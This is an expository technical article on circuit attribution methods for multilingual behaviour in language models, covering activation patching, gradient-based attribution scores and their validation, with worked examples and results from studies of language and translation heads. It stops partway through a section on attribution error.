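# Circuit attribution for multilingual behaviour in language models, and the controls that validate it

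## What it means for a component to carry a multilingual behaviour

Circuit attribution is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. Each method scores the parts, and the highest-scoring ones become candidates for a circuit, the set of parts that researchers hold responsible for the behaviour. In multilingual models, researchers have used these methods to identify "language heads", "translation heads" and heads "specific" to Hindi or French. How strong a claim such a label represents depends on how the model is built and what the experimenter did to it.

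### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and every later part of the model reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Because contributions add up, a part in an early layer can directly affect any later part.

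A component is either an attention head or an MLP block, the two parts of the model that write to the residual stream. At each position, an attention head weights earlier positions by how well they match a query and copies information from those with the most weight. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons and processes each position separately. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba that takes images as well as text, has 36 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 1,152 heads and 36 MLP blocks.

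After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one learned vector for every token in its vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score per possible next token, which a standard function turns into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the gap between two logits is nearly a sum too:

logit(A) − logit(B) ≈ Σ (u_A − u_B) · (output of component c), summed over all components c

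Here u_A and u_B are the learned vectors for tokens A and B. The formula leaves out a term for the embedding and a rescaling step just before the logits. It also counts only each component's direct contribution, so it misses the effect a head has by changing what later components compute, which can be large.

A model can be represented as a directed graph in which each component is a node and each route by which one component's output reaches another is an edge. A circuit is a small subgraph that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the minimal subgraph that produces the behaviour. However, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) observes that researchers usually test whether a set of components is sufficient and don't claim to have found the smallest one. This matters for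 claims such as a "French circuit", because a set containing half the model would pass a sufficiency test for almost any behaviour.

### Deleting an output, or swapping it

Suppose a model completes "The opposite of small is" with "large" and "Le contraire de petit est" with "grand", and one late attention head looks important for the French answer. (A real study would choose its answer words more carefully, since "grand" is also an English word.)

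Ablation replaces the head's output on the French prompt with zeros or with its average over many prompts. The experimenter then runs the later layers as usual and measures how far the preference for "grand" over "large" falls. But the head's output may encode several facts at once: that the text is French, that the task is to give an opposite, and that the word is "petit". Ablation removes all of this information, so a fall shows only that some of it mattered.

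Activation patching is more selective and uses a matched pair of prompts. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour (here, the French sentence), and the corrupted prompt changes the fact that decides it (here, the same sentence in English). The experimenter stores the head's output on one prompt and substitutes it for the head's output on the other. This tests only the information that differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it represents the landmark. In the antonym example, patching between two English prompts, one with "small" and the other with "hot", would trace the adjective but not the choice of language.

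The two directions of patching can give quite different results. In an invented example, the logit of "grand" minus the logit of "large" is +6 on the French prompt and −5 on the English one. Copying the head's French output into the English run (denoising) raises this difference from −5 to −1, closing 4 of the 11 points between the two prompts. Copying its English output into the French run (noising) lowers the difference only from +6 to +5. The head can therefore push the model considerably towards French, but the French answer hardly depends on it.

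### Four claims in "this head carries French"

Someone who reports that a head carries French might mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it predicts in the example | Experiment it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The head is necessary for French | Without the head, the French prompt stops giving "grand" | Ablation or noising on French prompts |
| The head is sufficient for French | The head's French output makes the English prompt give "grand" | Denoising on English prompts, or a run with only the circuit intact |
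| The head is specific to French | Removing the head hurts "grand" much more than German "groß" or Spanish "grande" | The same intervention across many languages |
| The head computes the choice of language | The head turns cues in the prompt into a choice; it does not add a fixed push or pass on an earlier choice | Changing the cues separately, tracing what the head reads, and trying a constant vector in its place |

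Machine translation provides good evidence that some attention heads are necessary for keeping to a target language. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) zeroed the roughly 1% of heads in Gemma-3-12B that were most involved in the target language. The model then mixed several languages within a sentence when translating out of English, which did not happen when they zeroed random heads. Translation into English got worse, but the output stayed in English whichever heads they removed. They attribute this to mostly English training data, and *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) gives the same main reason for the English bias of multilingual models in general. An ablation test can therefore fail to find "English heads" simply because the model defaults to English.

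A null result can also mislead when a model has more than one route to the same behaviour. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to name a coloured shape and zeroed 16 heads that they had identified as language heads. The answers switched to English in 99.6% of German runs, 88.4% of French runs and 0% of Chinese runs. The 16 heads do contribute to Chinese, because zeroing them together with 64 further heads switched 90% of the Chinese runs to English, while zeroing those 64 alone switched none. Chinese has two routes through the model, and either is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this kind of arrangement to an OR gate, where noising one input changes nothing but denoising either input restores the behaviour. In an AND gate, noising either input breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one does not restore it. They also describe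 backup heads, which take over part of a head's work when an experimenter removes it, making the removed head look less important than it is.

The choice of replacement value can change the answer completely. When Gandikota and colleagues set the same 16 heads to their average output on English prompts, every run came out in English, including the Chinese ones. This shows that the heads are sufficient to impose English on a run that would have stayed Chinese without them. It doesn't show that Chinese needs these heads, though a researcher who ran only this version might well report that it does.

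To test sufficiency itself, the same group copied the 16 heads' outputs from a run in another language. The answer switched to that language in 95.3% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads. Lasnier and colleagues took a prompt with no instruction to translate and added the mean outputs of two groups of heads, about 1% of heads for target language and 1% for meaning. The model then translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Adding either group alone worked poorly.

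These are strong results, but they do not identify *the* mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch establishes that intervening on the patched components shifts the output, but not whether other components would work as well or whether the model needs these ones. A late head's stored output already contains the results of every clean computation upstream of it, so patching the head can succeed even if it only passes those results on. The head's effect may also depend on later components. When Gandikota and colleagues froze the last three MLP blocks at their original outputs, the patch's success rate fell from 95.3% to 0.9%.

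Studies make the fewest comparisons when testing specificity, although it requires the most. *Focusing on Language* (2025) has a suitable design. It selects the top 2% of heads for each language, excludes those that matter for languages generally, disables each set in turn, and measures the damage on every language. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) sorts heads into English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic and miscellaneous. Because it compares only two languages, a "Hindi-specific" head could just as well be a head for any language other than English. This is plausible because *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used patching to locate the heads behind French, German, Italian and Spanish output, and found largely the same heads each time.

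A single head can write different vectors for different target languages, so "French head" is often the wrong name for the head, though it may fit the head's output. In Gemma-3-12B, Lasnier and colleagues compared the mean output of the strongest language head across translation directions. The outputs were similar when the target language was the same and mostly unrelated when it differed, with exceptions such as Spanish and French.

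A component can also fail to be specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, and ablated each circuit on every task. The circuits found with one standard attribution method were causally important but barely task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

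Experimenters are least likely to test the last claim, that the head computes the choice of language, even though readers are most likely to infer it. A head could add the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt in every language, and that vector could happen to favour "grand" over "large". Zeroing the head would weaken the French answer and make the head look necessary, although its output doesn't depend on the prompt. Patching its output between the French and English prompts would reveal this, because the two outputs are identical and the patch would change nothing.

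If a head's output is constant within each language and differs between languages, the head may just be passing on a choice made in earlier layers, and patching would not reveal this. The 16 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B seem to fit this description. Gandikota and colleagues reduced them to one vector per language, the difference between the heads' average summed output in that language and in English. Adding this vector at layer 24 switched English answers about coloured shapes to French in 100% of cases, to Chinese in 100% and to German in 75%. It worked less reliably on other prompts, with French falling to 65% when there was no image. The heads are in layers 19 to 35, but in Chinese runs with the heads zeroed, replacing the whole residual stream at the last prompt token with its English counterpart moved the answer most of the way to English from as early as layer 4. The language of the conversation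 was therefore present in the residual stream well before any of these heads acted. Finding where the model makes the choice would require examining earlier layers and varying the cues separately, for example with an English question that ends "answer in French".

### Three behaviours in one answer

The word "grand" is a correct answer both because it is French and because it means the opposite of "petit". A head that helps with either the language or the meaning will raise the logit of "grand". Three multilingual behaviours are easy to confuse in this way, and each needs its own pair of prompts.

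In the antonym pair, the meaning stays fixed and the language changes, so the behaviour is choosing the output language. Much of the observable computation for this choice happens in the later layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds representations that languages share, and changes the output language by intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers.

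Doing a task within a language is different, because the language is fixed. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make a verb agree with its subject in 29 languages. Each prompt contains a verb, an instruction to give its present tense, and a final pronoun. The clean and corrupted prompts are in the same language and differ only in the pronoun, such as "I" or "she", so a head that only signals that the language is Spanish contributes the same to both runs and should score near zero. The high-scoring heads overlapped considerably among languages that inflect verbs for person and number. *The Same but Different*, an earlier study of English and Chinese, also found that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process the two languages share. A head that matters for Spanish agreement may therefore handle agreement in other languages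 too.

Translation requires a model to carry meaning between languages as well as choose the output language. Lasnier and colleagues separated the two by corrupting their example translations in two ways. One version kept the meaning but put the translations into a mixture of other languages, and the other kept the target language but substituted unrelated sentences. The top 5% of heads identified with each version were mostly different, with a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all heads in either group) of 0.13. Gandikota and colleagues found a similar split when a model named shapes in images. Patching their 16 language heads changed the language of the answer but never the shape it named. Patching 32 other heads, which read the image, changed the shape in 82.0% of cases but never the language.

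Testing four claims for each of these behaviours across a thousand or more components takes many experiments, so researchers usually begin with one score per component, from ablation or a gradient estimate of the effect of patching. A head that adds one fixed vector on French prompts and another on English prompts can score high on both, even if it only passes on a choice that earlier layers made. When does a high score justify any of the four claims?

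## Choosing the prompts and the measure in each language

Patching tests only what differs between two prompts, so changing the pair can produce a different list of heads from the same model, as can changing the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses components that recognise a political leader or signal that the answer should be a country, because the model needs those components equally for both prompts.

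### Writing and filtering the pairs

Gidi and colleagues describe the most detailed procedure. They took verbs and their present-tense forms in 33 languages from UniMorph, a database of word forms, and added Chinese verbs from another dataset. They translated one template into every language: "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", followed by the verb form that the model has to produce. They tested four pronoun contrasts in both directions: "I" and singular "you", "I" and "he", "we" and "they", and "he" and "they".

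The fixed template keeps the two prompts aligned. Patching copies a head's output from a position in one run to the same position in the other, so each position must hold the same part of the sentence in both. If one subject takes two tokens and the other takes one, every later position shifts, and the patch replaces information about one word with information about another. An experimenter can drop such pairs or patch only at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. The template also includes the pronoun every time, even in languages such as Spanish where speakers usually omit it. This puts the cue in a known position but makes the text less natural.

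Verb forms need a separate check, because tokenisers don't split words along grammatical lines. Gidi and colleagues keep a verb only if its two forms differ only in the final token. Spanish "meter" (to put) passes, because "meto" splits into "met" and "o", and "metes" into "met" and "es". "Conocer" (to know) fails, because "conozco" splits into "con", "oz" and "co", and "conoces" into "con" and "oces".

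This filter probably removes many verbs whose stems change with the subject, so it favours regular ones. Because the filter depends on the tokeniser, "Spanish" covers a different set of verbs in each model. The filter also narrows the task, since the model has to supply only an ending when the prompt already contains "Yo met".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, applied a stricter rule to an earlier set of Spanish sentences, removing every word that splits into several tokens. They chose Google's Gemma models partly because their 256,000-token vocabulary includes many whole non-English words. Even so, the verbs in their test are all forms of "to be" and "to have".

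The last filter keeps only items that the model gets right. If the model fails an item, there is no successful agreement to trace, and including the item would mix unrelated errors into the average scores. The results therefore describe only the model's successes. In a language that the model handles badly, the remaining verbs are likely to be the easiest ones for it.

Gidi and colleagues required at least 50 surviving prompts for each combination of language and model, and ran the patching on 50 prompts per contrast. Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh dropped out altogether, leaving 29 of the original 34 languages. In 24 of these, the verb changes with the subject. In English it does so only in the third person singular, and in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish it doesn't change. These last four are a limited comparison group because Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely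 related.

### Two measures of recovery

Gidi and colleagues patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run and scored the result in two ways. Write y⁺ for the token that is right on the clean prompt, y⁻ for the token that is right on the corrupted prompt, and L(y) for the logit of token y. Target-logit recovery looks only at the right token:

target-logit recovery = average over prompts of [L_patched(y⁺) − L_corrupted(y⁺)]

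Minimal-pair recovery compares the two tokens. Let D be the average of L(y⁺) − L(y⁻) in a given run:

minimal-pair recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the preference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. In the invented antonym example earlier, the patch closed 4 of 11 points, so it would score 0.36.

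The numerator of the second formula is the target-logit recovery minus the same change for the rival token. Suppose the clean prompt ends in "Tú met", which calls for "es", and the corrupted one ends in "Yo met", which calls for "o". One head signals "a present-tense ending comes next" more strongly after "tú" than after "yo". Patching in its clean output raises the logits of both endings by 2. Patching in another head's clean output raises the logit of "es" by 1 and lowers that of "o" by 1.

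| Head | Change in "es" | Change in "o" | Target-logit recovery | Top line of minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals any present-tense ending | +2 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses between the endings | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Target-logit recovery ranks the wrong head first. Subtracting one form's logit from the other's removes any push that raises both equally. This includes a general push towards Spanish, but only if both forms are in the same language. If "grande" were compared with "large", that push would count in full. A constant push towards one of the two forms is a separate problem that matters most under ablation.

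Another weakness of a single logit is that it has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every logit does not change the model's probabilities, but it would increase target-logit recovery by 1.

The difference between two logits can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that on the corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the correct one. A patch that merely damages the model will bring the two logits closer together, so the correct logit minus the wrong one will rise even though the patch restored nothing. They recommend checking the two logits separately.

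Probabilities are harder to interpret because the same increase in a logit can change a probability by very different amounts, depending on where it starts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that the choice of measure can greatly affect the results when studying where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when measured by probability, but only 1.22 when measured by logit difference. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

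### Agreement across 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues ran both measures on six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama (two models), Mistral and Qwen. For each language they obtained a map with one score per head. They then correlated the maps of two languages, keeping the model, contrast and patching direction the same.

Under minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation between languages that conjugate was 0.59, with a range of 0.50 to 0.69 across the contrasts and directions. Under target-logit recovery, the correlations were lower and more scattered.

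D_clean − D_corrupted is the same for every head in a map, so dividing by it can't change the map's correlation with another map. On the same prompts, any gain in correlation must therefore come from subtracting the rival form. This supports the group's reading that languages share more of the work of choosing between endings than of the wider work of predicting a suitable verb form.

The correlation of 0.59 is an average with a standard deviation of 0.32, so some pairs of languages share much less. The group also took absolute values before correlating, which means a head that promotes the right ending in Spanish and suppresses it in Finnish would count as shared. The correlation shows that important heads are in similar places, but it is weaker evidence that they do the same thing.

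For languages without conjugation, only target-logit recovery is possible. Swedish "talar" (speak) is the same for every subject, so there is no wrong form whose logit could be subtracted. On this measure, two conjugating languages resembled each other much more than a conjugating language resembled a non-conjugating one. Non-conjugating languages didn't resemble one another much either.

English falls between languages that conjugate verbs for person and those that don't. "Speak" becomes "speaks" after "he" but stays the same after "I", "you", "we" and "they". In all six models, the English map was closer to those of conjugating languages when the contrast involved the third person singular. The shift was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1, and smaller in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

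This is the study's most convincing comparison, because the grammatical requirement changes while the language and the model stay the same. But a low correlation could have another explanation. Where the verb stays "speak", swapping "I" for "you" may hardly change its logit, in which case the map would be mostly noise and wouldn't correlate with anything. The low correlation would then mean there was little verb agreement to measure, and couldn't show that English uses different heads for it. The same doubt applies to Swedish and Chinese.

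The attention patterns help somewhat. The 20 highest-scoring heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun in conjugating languages, against 18% in non-conjugating languages. Heads that ranked in the top 20 for two languages also divided their attention very similarly in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. That figure overstates the match, because it compares only three shares (pronoun, infinitive and everything else), and "everything else" takes about 69%.

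Because Gidi and colleagues patched only attention heads, their maps don't show what later components do with the signal. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had already traced the signal further in Gemma 2B, for English and Spanish. They used pairs of sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb, where one sentence has a singular subject and the other a plural one. For a singular subject such as "executive", the measure is the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have".

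In both languages, the same attention head (head 7 in layer 13) contributed much to the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Its output varied mainly along a single direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block responded to this signal. Positive activations of the neuron promoted plural verbs, and negative activations promoted singular ones.

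They then computed the direction from English sentences alone and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences. This flipped the Spanish predictions from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. The model's other top predictions, such as prepositions, mostly stayed in place. This is much stronger evidence of sharing than a correlation between maps, because an intervention built in one language works in the other.

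The English and Spanish circuits weren't identical. The MLP block in layer 17 contributed more in Spanish than in English. It contains a neuron that promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. In Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, a different head carried the signal, and the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects.

The English verb changes form between "has" and "have", so Ferrando and Costa-jussà's test used a case where English, according to later results from 29 languages, most resembles a conjugating language. Pairs built on "I speak" and "you speak", where the verb stays the same, could have given a different impression of the same model.

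### When one language has no second form

Chinese verbs don't change for tense, so an English pair such as "walk" and "walked" has no Chinese counterpart. *The Same but Different*, an ICLR 2025 case study of English and Chinese, had to address this difference.

Its other task does allow pairs in both languages. The model reads "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In BLOOM-560M, how often each head was active correlated at 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions, against 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task. Patching showed heads with the same functions in both languages: detecting the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other name. Two separately trained models, one English and one Chinese, also had similar circuits.

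For tense, *The Same but Different* used prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", translated word for word into Chinese, with the model Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Chinese verbs have no separate past-tense form, so the study could neither subtract a rival logit nor patch between two Chinese answers. It instead used information flow routes, a method that scores each head's contribution to the residual stream in a single run, without a contrasting pair. The paper acknowledges that this method tends to find larger circuits and more generic components.

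Patching on the English pairs identified two heads in layer 19 that promote past-tense forms, a step specific to English. It missed several heads in layer 21 that copy the verb, because both prompts in an English pair call for the same verb. The researchers found them only by scoring how strongly each head promotes either form of the verb. Ablating the copying heads lowered the correct English past-tense verb by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking of next tokens, and Chinese verbs by 202. An experimenter who relied on the English pairs alone would have missed this part of the task, which the two languages share.

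The group also ablated the last few MLP blocks. The share of English items with the right verb as the top prediction fell from 58% to 18%, while the Chinese share fell only from 25% to 24%. This fits the idea that late MLP blocks add the English ending. But the model was already failing three-quarters of the Chinese items before the ablation, so the test doesn't show how it handles most of them.

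### Separating the target language from the meaning

Translation needs its own prompt pairs, because a translated word can be wrong in its language or in its meaning. Lasnier and colleagues gave the model five example translations and then a new sentence, with no instruction. They identified what they call language heads by corrupting the target language of the examples, as described earlier, and translation heads by corrupting the meaning.

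When the output is a whole sentence rather than a single word, the experimenter must choose the token at which to take the measure. The group fed the correct translation to the model token by token under both the clean and the corrupted prompt, and chose the position where the two sets of predictions differed most. Choosing the first token instead gave the same top two language heads in Gemma-3-4B, probably because the first word usually reveals the language.

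The measure was the log-probability of the correct next token. It doesn't change when the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary rise equally, but an attention head that raises the logits of both the correct token and a close rival can still receive credit.

When patching a translation head, the group inserted the head's average output over many clean prompts, each with a different sentence to translate, rather than its output from the matching clean prompt. This average can't carry the meaning of any particular sentence. At most it can carry something like "the answer should mean the same as the question". Translation heads are therefore better understood as signalling the task than as storing what a sentence means. Consistent with this, vectors built from these heads in one translation direction worked about as well in others, except in directions involving Wolof, which the model handles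 poorly.

The test that zeroed 1% of heads in Gemma-3-12B was run on both the language heads and the translation heads, using an instruction to translate with no examples. Without its language heads, the model mixed languages when translating out of English, as described earlier, and this made quality collapse. One output contains "un homme appelé Aristarchus said that the Solar System moved around the Sun". Without the translation heads, quality fell more gradually. In the published examples, the model still wrote French but often left out content. For example, it reduced two sentences about the scientific method to one short remark about science.

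When the model translated into English, the pattern reversed. Removing translation heads did severe damage, while removing language heads caused a slower decline. Zeroing randomly chosen heads had much less effect in either case. The published examples are only illustrations, and some of the outputs are nearly perfect. But the reversal is hard to explain if the heads in both groups are just generally important.

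### Varying language and content independently

Lasnier and colleagues' prompts fill three cells of a two-by-two grid: right language and right meaning, wrong language and right meaning, and right language and wrong meaning. The missing cell would contain unrelated sentences in mixed languages. With all four, an experimenter can also check whether a head's effect on language depends on content.

The antonym example extends naturally to a full grid. This version uses answers that clearly belong to one language.

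| Language | Opposite of "hot" | Opposite of "black" |
|---|---|---|
| English | "The opposite of hot is" → "cold" | "The opposite of black is" → "white" |
| French | "Le contraire de chaud est" → "froid" | "Le contraire de noir est" → "blanc" |

Moving down a column changes the language and keeps the content. Moving along a row does the reverse. Each run should record the logits of all four answers, which give two separate measures:

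language measure = ½ [L(froid) + L(blanc) − L(cold) − L(white)]

content measure = ½ [L(cold) + L(froid) − L(white) − L(blanc)]

The language measure is positive when the model prefers French. The content measure is positive when the model prefers the opposite of "hot", in either language.

The diagonal pairs are particularly useful because they change both the language and the adjective. Suppose an experimenter runs "The opposite of hot is" and patches in one head's output from "Le contraire de noir est". In this invented result, the logits change as follows.

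| | "cold" | "white" | "froid" | "blanc" | Language measure | Content measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| After the patch | 6 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The model now answers "froid", so only the language has changed. A researcher who recorded only "blanc" minus "cold" would see a rise of 8 points and couldn't tell whether the head had supplied the language, the content or both. Gandikota and colleagues' results with coloured shapes, described earlier, show the same separation in a real model.

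All four answers in the grid should be single tokens, or the experimenter should compare them at the first token where they differ. The model should also get all four prompts right; otherwise, poor performance on a French prompt could make a head look specific to English. The French and English prompts may split into different numbers of tokens, so patching at the last position is the safest choice for the columns and diagonals.

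The grid still changes the language of the question and the language of the answer together. A head that detects French input could therefore score as highly on the language measure as one that sets the output language. Adding the prompt "Answer in French: the opposite of hot is" separates the two, because the question is in English but the right answer is "froid".

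## Scoring components with gradients, and checking the scores

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component on each pair of prompts. Scoring all 1,188 components of Qwen3-VL-8B on 50 pairs would take 59,400 patched runs for one contrast in one language. Models have far more edges than components. Even GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from three passes through the model per pair.

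### A straight-line estimate of a patch

For a given component, let a be its output on the prompt that will receive the patch, a′ its output on the other prompt of the pair, and δ = a′ − a. Let M(a) be the measure as a function of this one output, with all earlier computations unchanged and all later components recomputed. Patching finds the true effect, M(a + δ) − M(a), by running the model again.

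A Taylor series writes the same effect as a sum:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

The vector g is the gradient of the measure at a, also called the readout direction. It lists how fast the measure rises as each number in the output increases. The matrix H, called the Hessian, records how that gradient itself changes as the output moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

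attribution score = g · δ

This assumes the measure keeps changing along δ at its initial rate. Suppose a head outputs just two numbers, (1, 2) on the English prompt and (3, 1) on the French one, so δ is (2, −1). If the gradient on the English prompt is (2, 1), the score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, so patching the French output into the English run should raise the preference for French by about 3 logits.

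The experimenter supplies a matched pair of prompts and a measure that has a gradient. One forward pass on each prompt gives every component's a and a′. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives every component's g. Each score then takes one subtraction and one dot product. The gradient must come from the run that receives the patch, so denoising and noising need separate backward passes. The language measure and the content measure from the antonym grid also need separate backward passes, but they can share the same forward passes.

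A simple curve shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose the output a is a single number, the measure is M(a) = 4a − a², and we patch a from 1 to 3. The measure is 3 at both ends, so the true effect is 0. But the gradient, 4 − 2a, is 2 at the start, and δ is 2, so the attribution score is 4. The measure rises until a reaches 2 and then falls back to 3, but the gradient at the start reflects only the rise.

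Adding the second-order term corrects the score's error. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the term is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4, which cancels the score exactly. Averaging the gradient along the path also gives the true effect, 0. The gradient falls evenly from 2 to −2, so its average is 0, and 0 × 2 = 0.

Starting at a = 2 produces the opposite mistake. The gradient there is 0, so a patch from 2 to 3 scores 0, but its true effect is −1. A ranking based on gradients can therefore include components that do nothing and leave out components that matter.

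### Scoring the connections

A component's score doesn't show which later components use its output. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced as a way of finding circuits, scores each edge from a sender u to a receiver v:

EAP score = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (gradient of the measure with respect to v's input)

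The change in the sender's output is the same for all of its edges, and only the gradient differs. For a head that seems to carry French, the scores could suggest whether its output affects the logits directly or through the last MLP blocks. EAP still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed and colleagues averaged the scores over many pairs, ranked the edges by absolute value and kept the top ones.

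They tested EAP on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. On two of them, EAP matched the known circuit better than ACDC, an automated method that tests edges by patching them. But EAP estimated the effects of patching poorly on the one task where they compared the two directly, completing Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and the scores were typically about twice the true effects. When they moved the worst-estimated edges gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the measure followed a curve that flattened out, much like the first half of the quadratic example.

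This result is from 2023 and covers one task in a small model, so it doesn't establish a general error rate for attribution patching. It does show that a method can recover a known circuit while estimating individual effects poorly.

EAP also fails completely with KL divergence, a common measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the unpatched run. Before any patch, the divergence is 0, its minimum, so its gradient is 0 and every edge scores 0.

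### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem of zero gradients with EAP-IG, which adds a technique called integrated gradients. It replaces the gradient at one point with an average over m inputs, each a blend of the two prompts' embeddings:

EAP-IG score = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · average over k = 1, …, m of (gradient with respect to v's input, on blend k)

Blend k is x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), where x holds the clean prompt's embeddings and x′ the corrupted prompt's. The method still produces one score per edge, but it now takes m forward and m backward passes, however many edges there are. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. In the quadratic example, five points placed the same way along the path give an estimate of 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect of 0 than the first-order estimate of 4.

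More points would bring the estimate in the example to 0, but they don't guarantee a component's true patching effect in a model. In the example, only the patched output changes along the path. EAP-IG blends the inputs, so every component's output changes at once, whereas a real patch replaces only one. Integrating along each component's own path would converge on the true effect, but it needs a separate set of backward passes for every component.

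Blending also requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens, because it mixes their embeddings position by position. This works for pairs that differ only in a pronoun, but an English sentence and its French translation often differ in length. Scoring only the last position solves this problem for ordinary patching, but not for blending.

Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by faithfulness. They ran the model on the clean prompt, gave every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, including English subject–verb agreement, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. On some tasks, circuits built from real patching scores were more faithful than both.

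### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the difference δ but multiplies it by something other than the gradient:

RelP score = δ · ρ

The vector ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a neural network's output. It works backwards from the measure and divides the credit among the inputs to each layer according to fixed rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that make the nonlinear parts of a transformer behave linearly. For example, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the stream itself, and RelP treats that number as a constant. It also treats attention weights and the input-dependent factor in an MLP's activation function as constants. Where two signals multiply each other, each gets half the credit.

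RelP scores each component using two forward passes and one backward pass, as attribution patching does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs for indirect object identification, the task of completing "Susan gave a drink to" with the other person's name. RelP was consistently closer to real patching across eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects measured by real patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

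The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, which matters for multilingual studies because many of them score only heads. A likely weakness is that RelP's rules hold attention weights constant, so its scores omit any effect a component has on where later heads attend. A head that responds to "answer in French" by making a later head attend to the word "French" could have a large patching effect and a low RelP score. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so a method could correlate perfectly with patching even if its scores were twice the patching effects. No set of scores establishes which components belong in a circuit, since EAP-IG and RelP can select quite different circuits for the same behaviour.

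| Method | Score | What it ranks | Passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | M(a + δ) − M(a), measured | Components or edges | One forward pass for each component or edge, plus the run that supplies a′ |
| Attribution patching | δ · gradient | Components | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP | Sender's δ · gradient at the receiver's input | Edges | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG | Sender's δ · average gradient over m blended inputs | Edges | m forward and m backward, plus the runs that supply δ |
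| RelP | δ · propagation coefficient | Components | 2 forward, 1 backward |

### Where the error comes from

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the error in an MLP neuron's score cannot be corrected using only the neuron's own curvature. This correction is easy to calculate from the second derivative of the neuron's activation function, but it assumes that most of the error arises inside the neuron. Across three model families, the curvature of the measure through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). The corrected scores had errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

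They conclude that most of the error comes from how later components respond to the patch. This probably matters for language heads, because the 16 that Gandikota and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-8B depend heavily on how the last three MLP blocks respond. A linear estimate extrapolates that response from its slope at the start.

Zhang and Wang turn the second-order term into a warning, called the reliability score:

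reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

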